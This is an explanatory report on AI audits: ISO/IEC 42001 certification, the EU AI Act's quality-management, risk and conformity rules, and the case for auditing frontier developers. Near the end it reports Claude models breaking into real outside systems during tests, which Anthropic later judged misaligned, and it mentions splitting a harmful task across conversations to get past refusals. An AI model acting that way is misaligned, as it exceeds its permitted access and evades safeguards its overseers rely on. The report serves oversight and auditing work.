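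The audit team discusses its findings with the company each day and settles their grades at the end of the visit. In LRQA's scheme, a nonconformity is major if part of the management system is missing or has failed, or if the situation casts significant doubt on the company's ability to meet its own policy, the law or its clients' requirements. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that has not yet significantly affected the system. An auditor would probably call one missing approval in fifteen releases minor. Never having run a bias test that the procedure requires would be major.

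A major nonconformity delays the certificate until a follow-up audit. If there are only minor nonconformities, the auditor can recommend certification once the company has described how it will correct them. LRQA's office then reviews the recommendation and the plan. A company can therefore receive its certificate before it has corrected every nonconformity, and the auditor checks the corrections at the next visit.

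CEN-CENELEC's draft defines corrective action as action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and prevent it from happening again. If the product manager only signed the missing approval afterwards, another release could go out unsigned next month. The vendor should find out why the release went out unsigned, and perhaps change its software so that nobody can launch a version without an approval.

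After certification, LRQA normally visits every six months. On these surveillance visits its auditors look at selected themes, which can include complaints, internal audits, corrective actions and changes to the system. If they find a major nonconformity, they normally return within three months, and the finding starts a process that can end with the company losing its certificate. Every three years the company has a renewal audit similar to stage 2, with another review of its documents.

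### What the certificate covers

A certificate applies to a stated scope, and large companies often certify only part of their AI business. When Amazon Web Services announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, it named four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025. Neither announcement means that an auditor found a particular model safe.

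A customer such as the retailer should first check the certificate's scope, because a vendor could truthfully advertise a certificate that covers only its interview-scheduling tool. The statement of applicability matters nearly as much, because two certified companies may have chosen different controls. LRQA's audit reports record which version of the statement the auditors reviewed. LRQA does not share these reports without the client's permission, except as the accreditation body requires, so the retailer would have to ask the vendor for them.

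### Article 17 and the meaning of "quality"

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own objectives for AI. Article 17 of the EU AI Act leaves providers of high-risk systems much less choice. It requires a quality management system (QMS) with thirteen elements, including a strategy for complying with the law, design and testing procedures, data management, risk management, incident reporting and a division of responsibility among managers and staff.

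Companies still have time to prepare. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. The regulation that postponed the high-risk obligations, published on EUR-Lex, cites delays in preparing the standards meant to help providers comply.

The European standard for this QMS is EN 18286:2026. According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, European committees did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 because the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it did not fully match the final text of the Act. Smith adds that a standard written to support the law may not leave a provider to make arbitrary choices, such as selecting its controls from a list.

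The two standards also differ in their aims. In the European draft, "quality" means that a product fulfils regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, in which quality includes what customers expect. Suppose the retailer is delighted with the CV tool because it halves the time spent on recruitment, but the vendor keeps no usable logs. The retailer's satisfaction would count in the vendor's favour under ISO 9001, but it can't make up for the missing logs under EN 18286, which treats them as a failure of quality.

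The narrow definition also limits what an auditor can record. If the tool often ranks good sales assistants below mediocre ones, the retailer has bought a poor product, but an auditor of the QMS can record a nonconformity only against a regulatory requirement, such as the one on accuracy.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a useful start on meeting EN 18286. A table in the draft European standard matches most of its main clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, and the rules on documenting nonconformities are identical. The table shows no counterpart for the regulatory compliance strategy or the clause on operation and control, which covers suppliers, changes, monitoring and serious incidents. This somewhat overstates the gap, because ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on suppliers in its annex and deals with nonconformities in clause 10. The retailer could not use EN 18286 in place of a certificate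 of its own, because the European standard is for organisations that provide AI systems and the retailer only uses one.

### The records an auditor would ask for

Anyone can read the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, but the finished standard is for sale, and its details may differ from the draft's. The scope statement, at least, has changed. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard, adds that the document is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems or put them into service. It also drops "improvement" from the draft's list of what the standard covers, though it still mentions improvement elsewhere.

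The draft requires documentation written for auditors. At the CV vendor, an auditor would probably start with the regulatory strategy in clause 4. For each of the Act's essential requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, the provider has to choose how it will comply. It can follow a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, follow common specifications adopted by the Commission, or use other standards and solutions of its own. If it chooses the last option, it has to justify the choice and provide objective evidence that it meets the requirement. The auditor would ask for a table showing the vendor's choice for every requirement, and would most closely examine those for which the vendor had devised its own solution.

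Clause 5 makes top management responsible for the quality policy, for resources and for assigning roles. Someone must have authority over the QMS and report on its performance, and a specific role must be accountable for approving the measures that reduce risk. The auditor would ask for the written description of these roles and for a recent report to the directors, and could also ask the named person whether they have ever stopped a release. The vendor can hire outsiders to do the work but remains responsible for it.

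Clause 6, on planning, covers risks to the QMS itself, such as losing the only employee who understands the bias tests. The draft includes a warning not to confuse these with the risks of the AI system, which belong to the risk management required by Article 9. The provider also sets verifiable quality objectives, which it must review regularly. The auditor would ask for the list of objectives with the latest results for each, and an unmeasured objective would be an obvious finding.

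To check competence under clause 7, the auditor would want training records and other evidence that staff are qualified for their roles. The vendor must have access to people who understand the tool's intended purpose and the relevant law, including fundamental rights. It must also consider how well the tool works for people with disabilities, which New York's impact ratios don't cover. A small company may hire an outside adviser for this expertise, and the auditor could then ask for the contract and an example of the adviser's work.

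Design control begins with the intended purpose. The vendor turns legal requirements into requirements for the tool that are complete, unambiguous, consistent with one another and possible to check. For example, a tester could check "A recruiter can open any CV regardless of its score", but "Supports human oversight" would be too vague. The vendor must review and approve the requirements before the product goes on the market, so the auditor would ask for the signed review and compare its date with the launch date.

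The draft treats verification and validation as separate activities, although a provider may carry them out together. Verification checks whether the system meets its specifications, and validation checks whether those specifications are adequate for the intended purpose. If the vendor specified that the tool must extract dates of employment correctly from 98% of CVs, a test on a thousand CVs could verify that. Validation would include checking whether a score based on those dates is a sensible way to rank people for shop work. For recruitment tools, the draft describes consultation with workers and their representatives as essential for knowing which effects to investigate, but this is an example under a recommendation, not a requirement.

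The auditor would ask for the test plan, the results and the decision that followed. The plan must include limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results. The dates matter here as well, because the test loses much of its value if the vendor wrote the limit after seeing the results, even if the file looks complete. The draft leaves the first choice of limit to the vendor. If a vendor accepted an impact ratio of 0.6, an auditor could object only by finding a legal requirement that this violates or showing that it conflicts with the vendor's own risk assessment. The draft is still stricter than Local Law 144, which doesn't require the employer to set a limit.

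Under data management, the provider needs procedures for everything it does with data before release, from acquisition and labelling to storage and retention. The auditor could pick one batch of test CVs and ask where it came from, who labelled applicants as good, what instructions the labellers had, and when the provider will delete it. The provider must also have a way to destroy or archive data it no longer uses when it retires a system.

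A vendor that rents its language model would find the clause on suppliers difficult to meet. The vendor must set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance, re-evaluate them, and keep what they supply under the control of its QMS. The auditor would ask for the original assessment of the model's developer and the tests the vendor ran before accepting the latest model. The draft recommends that providers tell suppliers about any planned checks on the suppliers' premises. A small software firm is unlikely to be allowed to inspect a frontier developer, so it would have to rely on its contract, the developer's published documents and its own tests.

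The best record of how a vendor handles nonconformities is probably the history of a single complaint. Suppose an applicant reports that the tool ignored qualifications from abroad. The auditor would follow the complaint from the day it arrived, checking that the vendor decided how serious it was, looked for the cause and for similar faults, corrected the problem, and later confirmed that the correction worked. Serious incidents have deadlines that are easy to audit. The draft allows two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died and 15 days for the rest.

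Managers must review the whole QMS at planned intervals against clear and measurable criteria. They should consider complaints, audit results and the performance of AI systems in use, and record what they decide to change. They must also hold a review if the investigation of a serious incident finds the QMS inadequate. The auditor would read the minutes of two successive reviews to see whether anyone carried out the decisions of the first. The draft also describes an optional channel for staff and contractors to report concerns, anonymously if they wish.

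### What the October 2026 citation means

The formal vote on the standard closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN, and Digital Policy Alert gives 12 July as the date of adoption. The standard gained legal effect in October, when the European Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission reviews a finished standard and cites it only if the assessment is positive, according to its reply published by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

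An annex to the draft of EN 18286 lists the provisions for which following the standard gives a presumption of compliance once the Official Journal cites it. They are the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation, nearly all of Article 17(1), and Article 72, on monitoring after release. For the risk management element of Article 17, the presumption applies only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. According to the annex, the standard does not cover Article 17(2), which allows a provider to adapt its quality management system to its size. The presumption lasts only while the Official Journal lists the standard.

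Whether the presumption fully extends to Article 17 is less clear than the annex suggests. The European Commission's request for the standards, written before the Act was amended in 2026, describes the presumption as covering high-risk systems and the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 instead deals with the provider's organisation. Smith, writing while the draft was open for comment, said only that the standard would "hopefully" give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A provider that intends to rely on the presumption should read the decision and the annex to the published standard, which take precedence over the draft.

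The vendor could not use EN 18286 alone to show that its CV tool is accurate, secure or properly supervised. CEN-CENELEC is preparing separate standards for those requirements. BSI (2026), a certification company, says the conformity assessment for AI in regulated products such as medical devices includes reviewing the technical documentation and verifying models and datasets, as well as assessing the QMS.

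The law also does not require an independent audit of every QMS. Smith notes that most providers of high-risk systems may check their own QMS under a procedure called internal control, while certain biometric systems need an outside assessment by a notified body. A vendor of hiring software would normally use internal control, so it could lawfully sell the CV tool without an outside audit, though it might pay for one to reassure customers.

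Who writes these standards matters because they carry so much legal weight. The draft was open for public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner and liaison organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of equality bodies, could send comments to the committee. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has still pressed the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work. Applicants who want to know the criteria for a QMS audit would have to buy the finished standard.

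### What a sample can miss

LRQA warns its clients that auditors work from samples, so an area without findings may still have problems.

Suppose 5% of the vendor's change records lack the required approval, and the auditor picks 20 at random. Each record has a 95% chance of being in order, so the chance that all 20 are in order and the auditor finds nothing wrong is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This assumes a large number of records. If there were only 200, ten of them without approval, the chance would be 34%.

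| Share of records without approval | Chance of missing them all with 10 records | With 20 records | With 60 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.2% |

An auditor who checks 20 records can detect a procedure that staff often ignore, but can easily miss one that they ignore occasionally. If 14% of all records lacked approval, a sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty. To have only a 5% risk of missing a 5% failure rate, the auditor needs to check 59 records, and a similar number for training, complaints, suppliers and every other procedure that matters.

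Repeated visits make auditors less likely to miss the fault. If it persisted and they drew a new random sample of 20 change records on each of three visits, the chance of missing it every time would fall to about 5%. But surveillance visits cover selected themes, so the auditors may not look at change records each time. The auditor needs to find only one bad record, because the vendor then has to work out how far the problem extends and whether similar faults exist elsewhere.

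Auditors can also choose records by judgement. Emergency changes made on a Friday night are more likely to lack approval than routine ones, so an experienced auditor might ask for those first. This makes faults easier to find, but the auditor cannot use the result to estimate how common they are.

A sample of change records can only include changes that were recorded. If engineers sometimes change the tool without creating a record, 200 perfect records would not reveal those changes. The auditor should compare the list of records with something the approval process doesn't produce, such as the software's version history, and ask for the paperwork behind each version found there.

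The number of missing approvals is also a poor measure of the harm. Of twenty unapproved changes, nineteen might correct spelling mistakes in the menus and one might alter how the tool scores every applicant. An approval can be just as uninformative, because a manager may have signed off a change without understanding it. To judge whether a particular version should have gone on sale, the auditor would need to examine its design, its test results and the risks the vendor accepted.

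## The case for auditing the product against the law: risk assessment, technical documentation and conformity

European law already requires this kind of examination for lifts and medical devices. Before anyone rides in a new lift, its manufacturer has to show that it meets safety requirements, so passengers don't need to understand the brakes or trust the company. People who favour auditing the product want the same for AI systems that could seriously harm people. The provider would have to show that the version it plans to sell meets binding requirements, and keep checking it after the sale.

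The best argument for this approach is that it can find problems before they harm people. An auditor who measures outcomes can't count the CV tool's rejections until it has rejected people. Some harms are too severe to wait for, and others are so rare that they take a long time to detect. If software that reads scans missed one tumour in 5,000 because of a particular make of scanner, a hospital might use it for years before anyone noticed.

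The EU AI Act's requirements are also binding. Once they apply, a provider may not sell a high-risk system that fails them, and national authorities can order it to correct or withdraw one. By contrast, an employer in New York can keep using a tool whatever its impact ratio, and an organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives. How strict the Act is in practice depends largely on how much risk the provider may accept and who checks its judgement. On both points the Act is more lenient than the comparison with lifts suggests.

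### Which systems have to conform

An auditor first has to establish whether the system is high-risk, because only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before they go on sale. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, for which existing product law requires an outside assessment, as is the case for many medical devices. It can also fall under one of the eight areas of use in Annex III of the Act, which include education, policing and employment.

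The CV tool falls under the employment category of Annex III. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence decisions. It must write down its reasons before the sale, and an authority can ask to see them. But systems that profile people can't be exempted, and scoring applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling. The vendor therefore couldn't avoid the rules by arguing that recruiters make the final decision, as employers in New York can.

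### Risk assessment under Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system and to review it regularly (current text: European Commission, *Article 9*). It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the assessment excludes commercial risks to the vendor, such as losing a customer.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), draft European standard prEN 18228, defines the terms used in risk assessment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. Harm means injury to someone's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under these definitions, a person can suffer harm without losing anything or even noticing. For example, reading someone's private data without consent is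 enough to interfere with their right to privacy.

The provider begins by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. That purpose includes whatever the provider promises in its sales material, so an auditor should compare the risk file with the provider's website. If the file describes a tool that helps recruiters sort CVs, but the provider advertises that recruiters will never have to read most of them, the risk assessment doesn't cover the product being sold. The auditor would also look for risks that are missing from the file but appear in complaints or in reports about similar tools. Providers must consider vulnerable groups, which under the draft standard can include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood, as many job applicants could.

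Next, the provider estimates each risk, both for the intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is any use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour could lead to, whether deliberate or not. For example, if the vendor's instructions tell recruiters to look through the whole ranking, reading only the first page is misuse, and it is foreseeable because recruiters are busy. An auditor would ask what evidence supports each estimate. The draft doesn't require a number for severity, but calling a risk "unlikely" without evidence should count as a gap in the file.

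The provider then adopts controls in the order Article 9 sets. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design as far as is technically feasible, then add measures to control the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning is easier to add than a design change, so the auditor should check whether the provider relied on a warning when it could have changed the design. The auditor would also confirm that each control exists in the version on sale and doesn't create a new risk.

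Once the controls are in place, the provider judges the residual risk. The risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the system's overall risk, since small risks can add up to a large one. The Act gives no numerical limit. The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no levels. It defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", which leaves much room for disagreement. An auditor can at least check that the provider set its criteria before it saw the results, that it had evidence for them and that someone with authority approved them. The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law sometimes allows others to interfere with. An auditor could object if the provider had weighed an absolute right against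 commercial benefits.

Testing supports all of these steps. The provider must test the system before release, and *Article 9*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". After release, the provider must update the risk assessment with what it learns from customers' use. The auditor would compare the date of the latest complaint about a risk with the date the provider last revised the entry for that risk.

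Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the retailer dismissed half its recruiters and told the rest to trust the scores, the vendor's risk file might cover only part of the danger.

The standard that should make these duties more precise is unfinished. CEN-CENELEC opened the draft for comment on 7 May 2026, and the German version, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comment from 11 September to 11 November. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, after which the Commission would still have to cite the standard.

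### One entry in the risk file

Suppose the vendor has noticed that its tool may penalise career breaks. The invented entry below follows that risk from hazard to residual risk.

| Item | The vendor's entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The language model treats a gap in employment as a sign of an unreliable worker. |
| Hazardous situation | A woman who took two years off to raise a child applies for a shop job, and the tool scores her CV. |
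| Foreseeable misuse | In busy weeks, recruiters read only the first page of the ranking. |
| Harm | She loses the chance of an interview. Most people who take such breaks are women, so this may also be sex discrimination. |
| Severity | High. It affects her income, and she will probably never learn the reason. |
| Probability before controls | In 60 of 500 pairs of CVs that differed only in the break (12%), the CV with the break scored over two points lower. About 100 in 1,000 applicants have such a break, so about 12 would lose points, and an estimated 3 of them would drop off the first page. |
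| Control by design | The tool removes employment dates before the model scores the CV, and counts years of experience separately. |
| Further control | Each first page includes five CVs chosen at random from lower in the ranking. |
| Information | The instructions and training explain why recruiters should look beyond the first page. |
| Threshold, set before the final test | A pair fails if the CV with the break scores over two points lower. The failure rate must be below 1%, with 95% confidence. |
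| Test result | No failures in 299 new pairs. |
| Residual risk | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants lose over two points because of a break, and fewer than 1 in 4,000 drop off the first page. The product director accepts this risk. |

This entry is fairly good, but an auditor could still challenge several parts of it, most importantly the definition of a failure. If hundreds of applicants have similar scores, losing two points could move someone down thirty places, and the vendor should explain why it considers that harmless. The vendor also needs evidence from real rankings for its estimate that a quarter of the affected applicants would drop off the first page, and for its assumption that this share stays the same after the changes.

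The design change might not work as well on real CVs as on the test pairs. An applicant may write that she "returned to work after raising two children", which reveals the break even without the dates. Removing dates could also cause the system to give too much credit to experience from twenty years ago, so the auditor would expect a separate entry for that risk.

Someone still has to decide whether one applicant in 4,000 is acceptable. The vendor might argue that human recruiters also penalise career breaks, perhaps more often. That comparison would be relevant if the vendor had measured how often recruiters do so, but it wouldn't show whether the vendor could reduce the risk further at a reasonable cost. An auditor can check the evidence for the figure but, as with the limits in the vendor's test plan, could rarely record a nonconformity just because the figure seems too high.

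### How many tests a threshold requires

The figure of 299 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the tool fails on exactly 1% of pairs. It then has a 0.99 chance of passing on any one pair, and the chance that it passes on *n* independent pairs in a row is 0.99ⁿ. The vendor wants this chance to be no higher than 5%, so that a tool this bad would rarely produce a perfect result:

- 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

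The vendor therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. The same calculation gave 59 records for an auditor looking for a 5% rate of missing approvals. Stricter thresholds require many more trials, and showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 without a failure.

A good tool can easily fail this test. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The vendor could plan a larger test, with 473 trials to allow one failure or 628 to allow two, but the vendor has to choose the plan before the test starts.

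This is why the Act requires thresholds to be fixed in advance. A vendor whose tool fails 1% of the time could run the 299-pair test ten times with new pairs and have about a 40% chance of at least one perfect result. If it filed only that result, the paperwork would look faultless. The auditor should ask for the logs of every test run on the version.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Changing the name on one CV 299 times doesn't produce 299 independent trials, because a tool that handles the original well will probably handle the copies well. Pairs written by the vendor's engineers may be tidier than real applications. A single result for all applicants can hide a failure in a small group. Testing each of the fourteen groups in New York's combined table to this standard would take 4,186 pairs.

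### Technical documentation and the other requirements

The provider must collect its evidence in the technical documentation, a file it prepares before the sale and keeps up to date. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include the intended purpose, the design and the reasons for the main design choices, where the data came from, the risk management system, the human oversight arrangements, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. An auditor reading the CV tool's file should be able to trace each claim in the instructions to a design decision and a test.

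Much of the vendor's file depends on the company that trained the language model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act to expressly cover suppliers of AI models. The supplier and the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The auditor would ask for this agreement early, because without it the vendor may be unable to answer basic questions about its own product.

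Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translated the Act's obligations into eleven requirements and listed ways to verify each one. Each method is either a control, which the auditor checks by examining documents, procedures or safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. The table gives examples for every requirement except risk management. Where the paper lists no control or no test for a requirement, the table suggests one for the CV tool.

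| Requirement | Documents and controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Records of where the data came from and how staff changed it | Search the datasets for groups that are missing or too small |
| Technical documentation | Intended purpose, design and data sources, set out as Annex IV requires | Evidence that the system meets its performance targets |
| Logging | Version records, and rules on how long to keep logs | None listed. The auditor could submit a CV and look for it in the log |
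| Instructions for deployers | Known limits and risks, in plain language | Check that people can understand the system's explanations of its outputs |
| Human oversight | Confirmation that a person can take control | None listed. The auditor could ask a recruiter to overrule a score |
| Accuracy | None listed. The auditor could compare the accuracy stated in the instructions with the test reports | Check that the system's confidence matches how often it is right |
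| Robustness | A procedure for handing over to a person if the system fails | Extreme loads, unusual inputs and data that change over time |
| Cybersecurity | Access rights that depend on a person's role | Red-teaming, and checks that data are encrypted |

Of the 66 methods in the full mapping, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. Some of this imbalance is reasonable because an auditor can only verify a retention policy or a division of responsibility from records. But it also affects requirements that are easy to test. All seven methods for human oversight are controls, although an auditor could learn more from an afternoon with a recruiter than from a written statement that a score can be overruled. Several of the tests only check whether the provider has carried out a test, which an auditor could do without using the system.

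The mapping is a useful checklist, but it has no legal force, and some of its methods, such as appointing an independent ethics committee, go further than the Act. Buscemi and colleagues tried it on one system, software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, and showed how it can organise an assessment. Finding out whether its checks catch faults would require a trial on systems with known faults.

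Data governance is the requirement most likely to help with the problems New York's auditors faced. In exceptional cases, providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to deployers, so the retailer could use such data. It would have to show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work, restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it had corrected the bias. The amendments don't oblige deployers to look for bias.

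Most of the supporting standards are still drafts. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, and CEN's draft on cybersecurity both reached the comment stage in May 2026.

### Who does the assessment

Article 43 of the Act determines who checks all this evidence, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems the answer is the provider itself.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
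|---|---|---|
| Seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |

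Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces the short rules for internal control, which require three checks by the provider. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the essential requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the monitoring after release match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the symbol found on toys and electrical goods sold in the EU.

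The CV vendor can do all of this without any outsider seeing the file. A CE mark on its tool would mean the vendor had declared it compliant, so the retailer shouldn't treat the mark as the result of an independent audit.

The Act's preamble justifies this choice on the grounds that product certifiers still had limited experience with AI and that the risks of stand-alone systems differ from those of physical products. It describes the limit on outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase. Paragraph 6 of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* allows the Commission to extend Annex VII to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. There is also a reasonable practical argument for self-assessment, because the vendor knows its product best and a supervisory authority can demand the file later and penalise false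 statements.

That argument depends on authorities asking for files. European authorities have wider powers than New York City's, but a European authority that relied on complaints, as the city mainly did, would probably hear about very few CV tools.

Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI requires only one assessment of the quality management system, whereas Annex VII includes continuing surveillance. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of outside assessors, so they have a professional interest in the subject. Their comparison is still accurate, and the difference matters for a vendor that releases a new version every month.

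### What a notified body can demand

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and, separately, the technical documentation of the AI system. It has much better access than most of the auditors in New York had. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, the official online text, gives it these rights:

- full access to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and as far as its task requires, including remote access
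- further evidence from the provider, or further tests
- tests of its own, which it must carry out where appropriate if the provider's tests don't satisfy it
- access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after a reasoned request and once all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient
- entry to the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system

If the training data fail the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body returns for periodic audits and may run more tests. A manufacturer can still deceive an assessor with extensive rights, as a French maker of breast implants did for years.

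The provision on model access allows white-box access only as a last resort. This protects trade secrets but could slow down an assessment focused mainly on the model's behaviour. A provider that rents its model may also not have the parameters to hand over, and would depend on its written agreement with the supplier.

Notified bodies don't yet have a common method for this work. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, describes a planned standard, prEN 18285, that would set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence for each requirement.

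### AI inside regulated products

Laws on medical devices, toys and lifts already set out procedures for manufacturers to show that their products comply. The AI Act adds its requirements to those procedures so that companies don't need two separate assessments. Jacobs and colleagues compared the procedures in each of these laws with Annex VII of the AI Act and found large differences. Some of the procedures require no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system, because legislators wrote them with physical products in mind.

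Inspecting the product may be enough for a pressure vessel, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for AI. A system that goes on learning can get worse after the inspection, and an inspector can't fully predict the behaviour of an opaque model. The assessor therefore also has to know how the company deals with changes and surprises. Examining only the company would be just as incomplete. Jacobs and colleagues criticised the Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus because it added a check of the quality management system but dropped the notified body's rights to data, tests and the model. For some products, an assessor could then have examined the company without examining the AI system.

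The final regulation largely addresses this criticism. The new Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system, with surveillance afterwards, and keeps the rights to data, further tests and the model. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, and manufacturers may still do so only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's essential requirements. Most of those standards are still in draft, so this option is of little use for now.

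Exceptions in product law create another gap. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, and that law may exempt some products for reasons unrelated to AI. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in the highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs a diagnosis in which an error could be fatal. Because of the exemption, the AI in such a device is subject to none of the requirements for high-risk systems. The 2026 changes to the classification rule don't address this case.

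They do remove some products from the category. An AI component used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The regulation also takes machinery out of the ordinary procedure. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

### The new dates and the supply of notified bodies

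The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to the CV tool from 2 August 2026. The European Union has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the amending regulation, the reasons include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems on the market before these dates can stay there without a conformity assessment until their design changes significantly. The CV vendor could therefore avoid the requirements for a while by launching its tool in November 2027. But it releases a new version every month, and one of these might soon change the design enough to require an assessment.

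Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may describe their systems on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. An auditor will have to check these exceptions before choosing which requirements to use as audit criteria.

There may not be enough notified bodies. *Article 35* requires the European Commission to keep a public, up-to-date list of them, which shows the current number. The number was probably small in 2026, because each country needs a notifying authority before it can designate a notified body. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act, only nine of the 27 member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by mid-June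 2026, and six had designated neither.

The amendments try to speed this up. An organisation applying to assess AI under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application if the product law provides for one. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them if earlier checks covered their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it may expire about six months before the requirements for these products begin to apply.

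Providers of biometric systems have the tightest schedule. They can choose self-assessment only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications. If these are still incomplete in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need an outside assessment. A notified body can carry one out only if its designation covers biometric AI.

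## The case for auditing the developer's safety claims

The vendor of the CV-screening tool knows only what the developer of the underlying language model chooses to explain about it. The developer also has models the vendor has never heard of, including some that only the developer's staff use. An auditor checking the CV tool would have no reason to ask about them.

People who favour auditing the developer argue that some of the worst harms could begin at the developer, before any product reaches a customer. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to a critic whose account Mowshowitz (2026) repeats in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents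 were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. In its own September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. An outside auditor could have tested the first explanation before Congress had to rely on it.

Theft is another source of harm. Someone who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run it without any of the developer's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. Poor decisions are a third source of harm. For example, managers might press the safety team to approve a model early to meet a launch date.

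Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. They limit their proposal to frontier developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best, and to models whose weights the company keeps private.

### Why one safe model doesn't mean a safe company

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still draw the wrong conclusions about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways auditors make it.

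A developer may have dozens of versions of its models, including research models, previews for partners and copies adapted for particular customers. If the auditor examines only the public chatbot, which is probably the most carefully controlled, the finding doesn't apply to an internal version with fewer filters and wider permissions. The CV vendor might also be renting a version whose safeguards differ from those the auditor saw. A model also becomes riskier or safer when the developer changes its filters, its instructions or the tools it can use.

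Parts of a system that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help if the user splits the task across several. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk under strong controls. A company can also protect its public service well but store the model's weights on a poorly secured internal network, and a favorable report on the service would leave out this greater danger.

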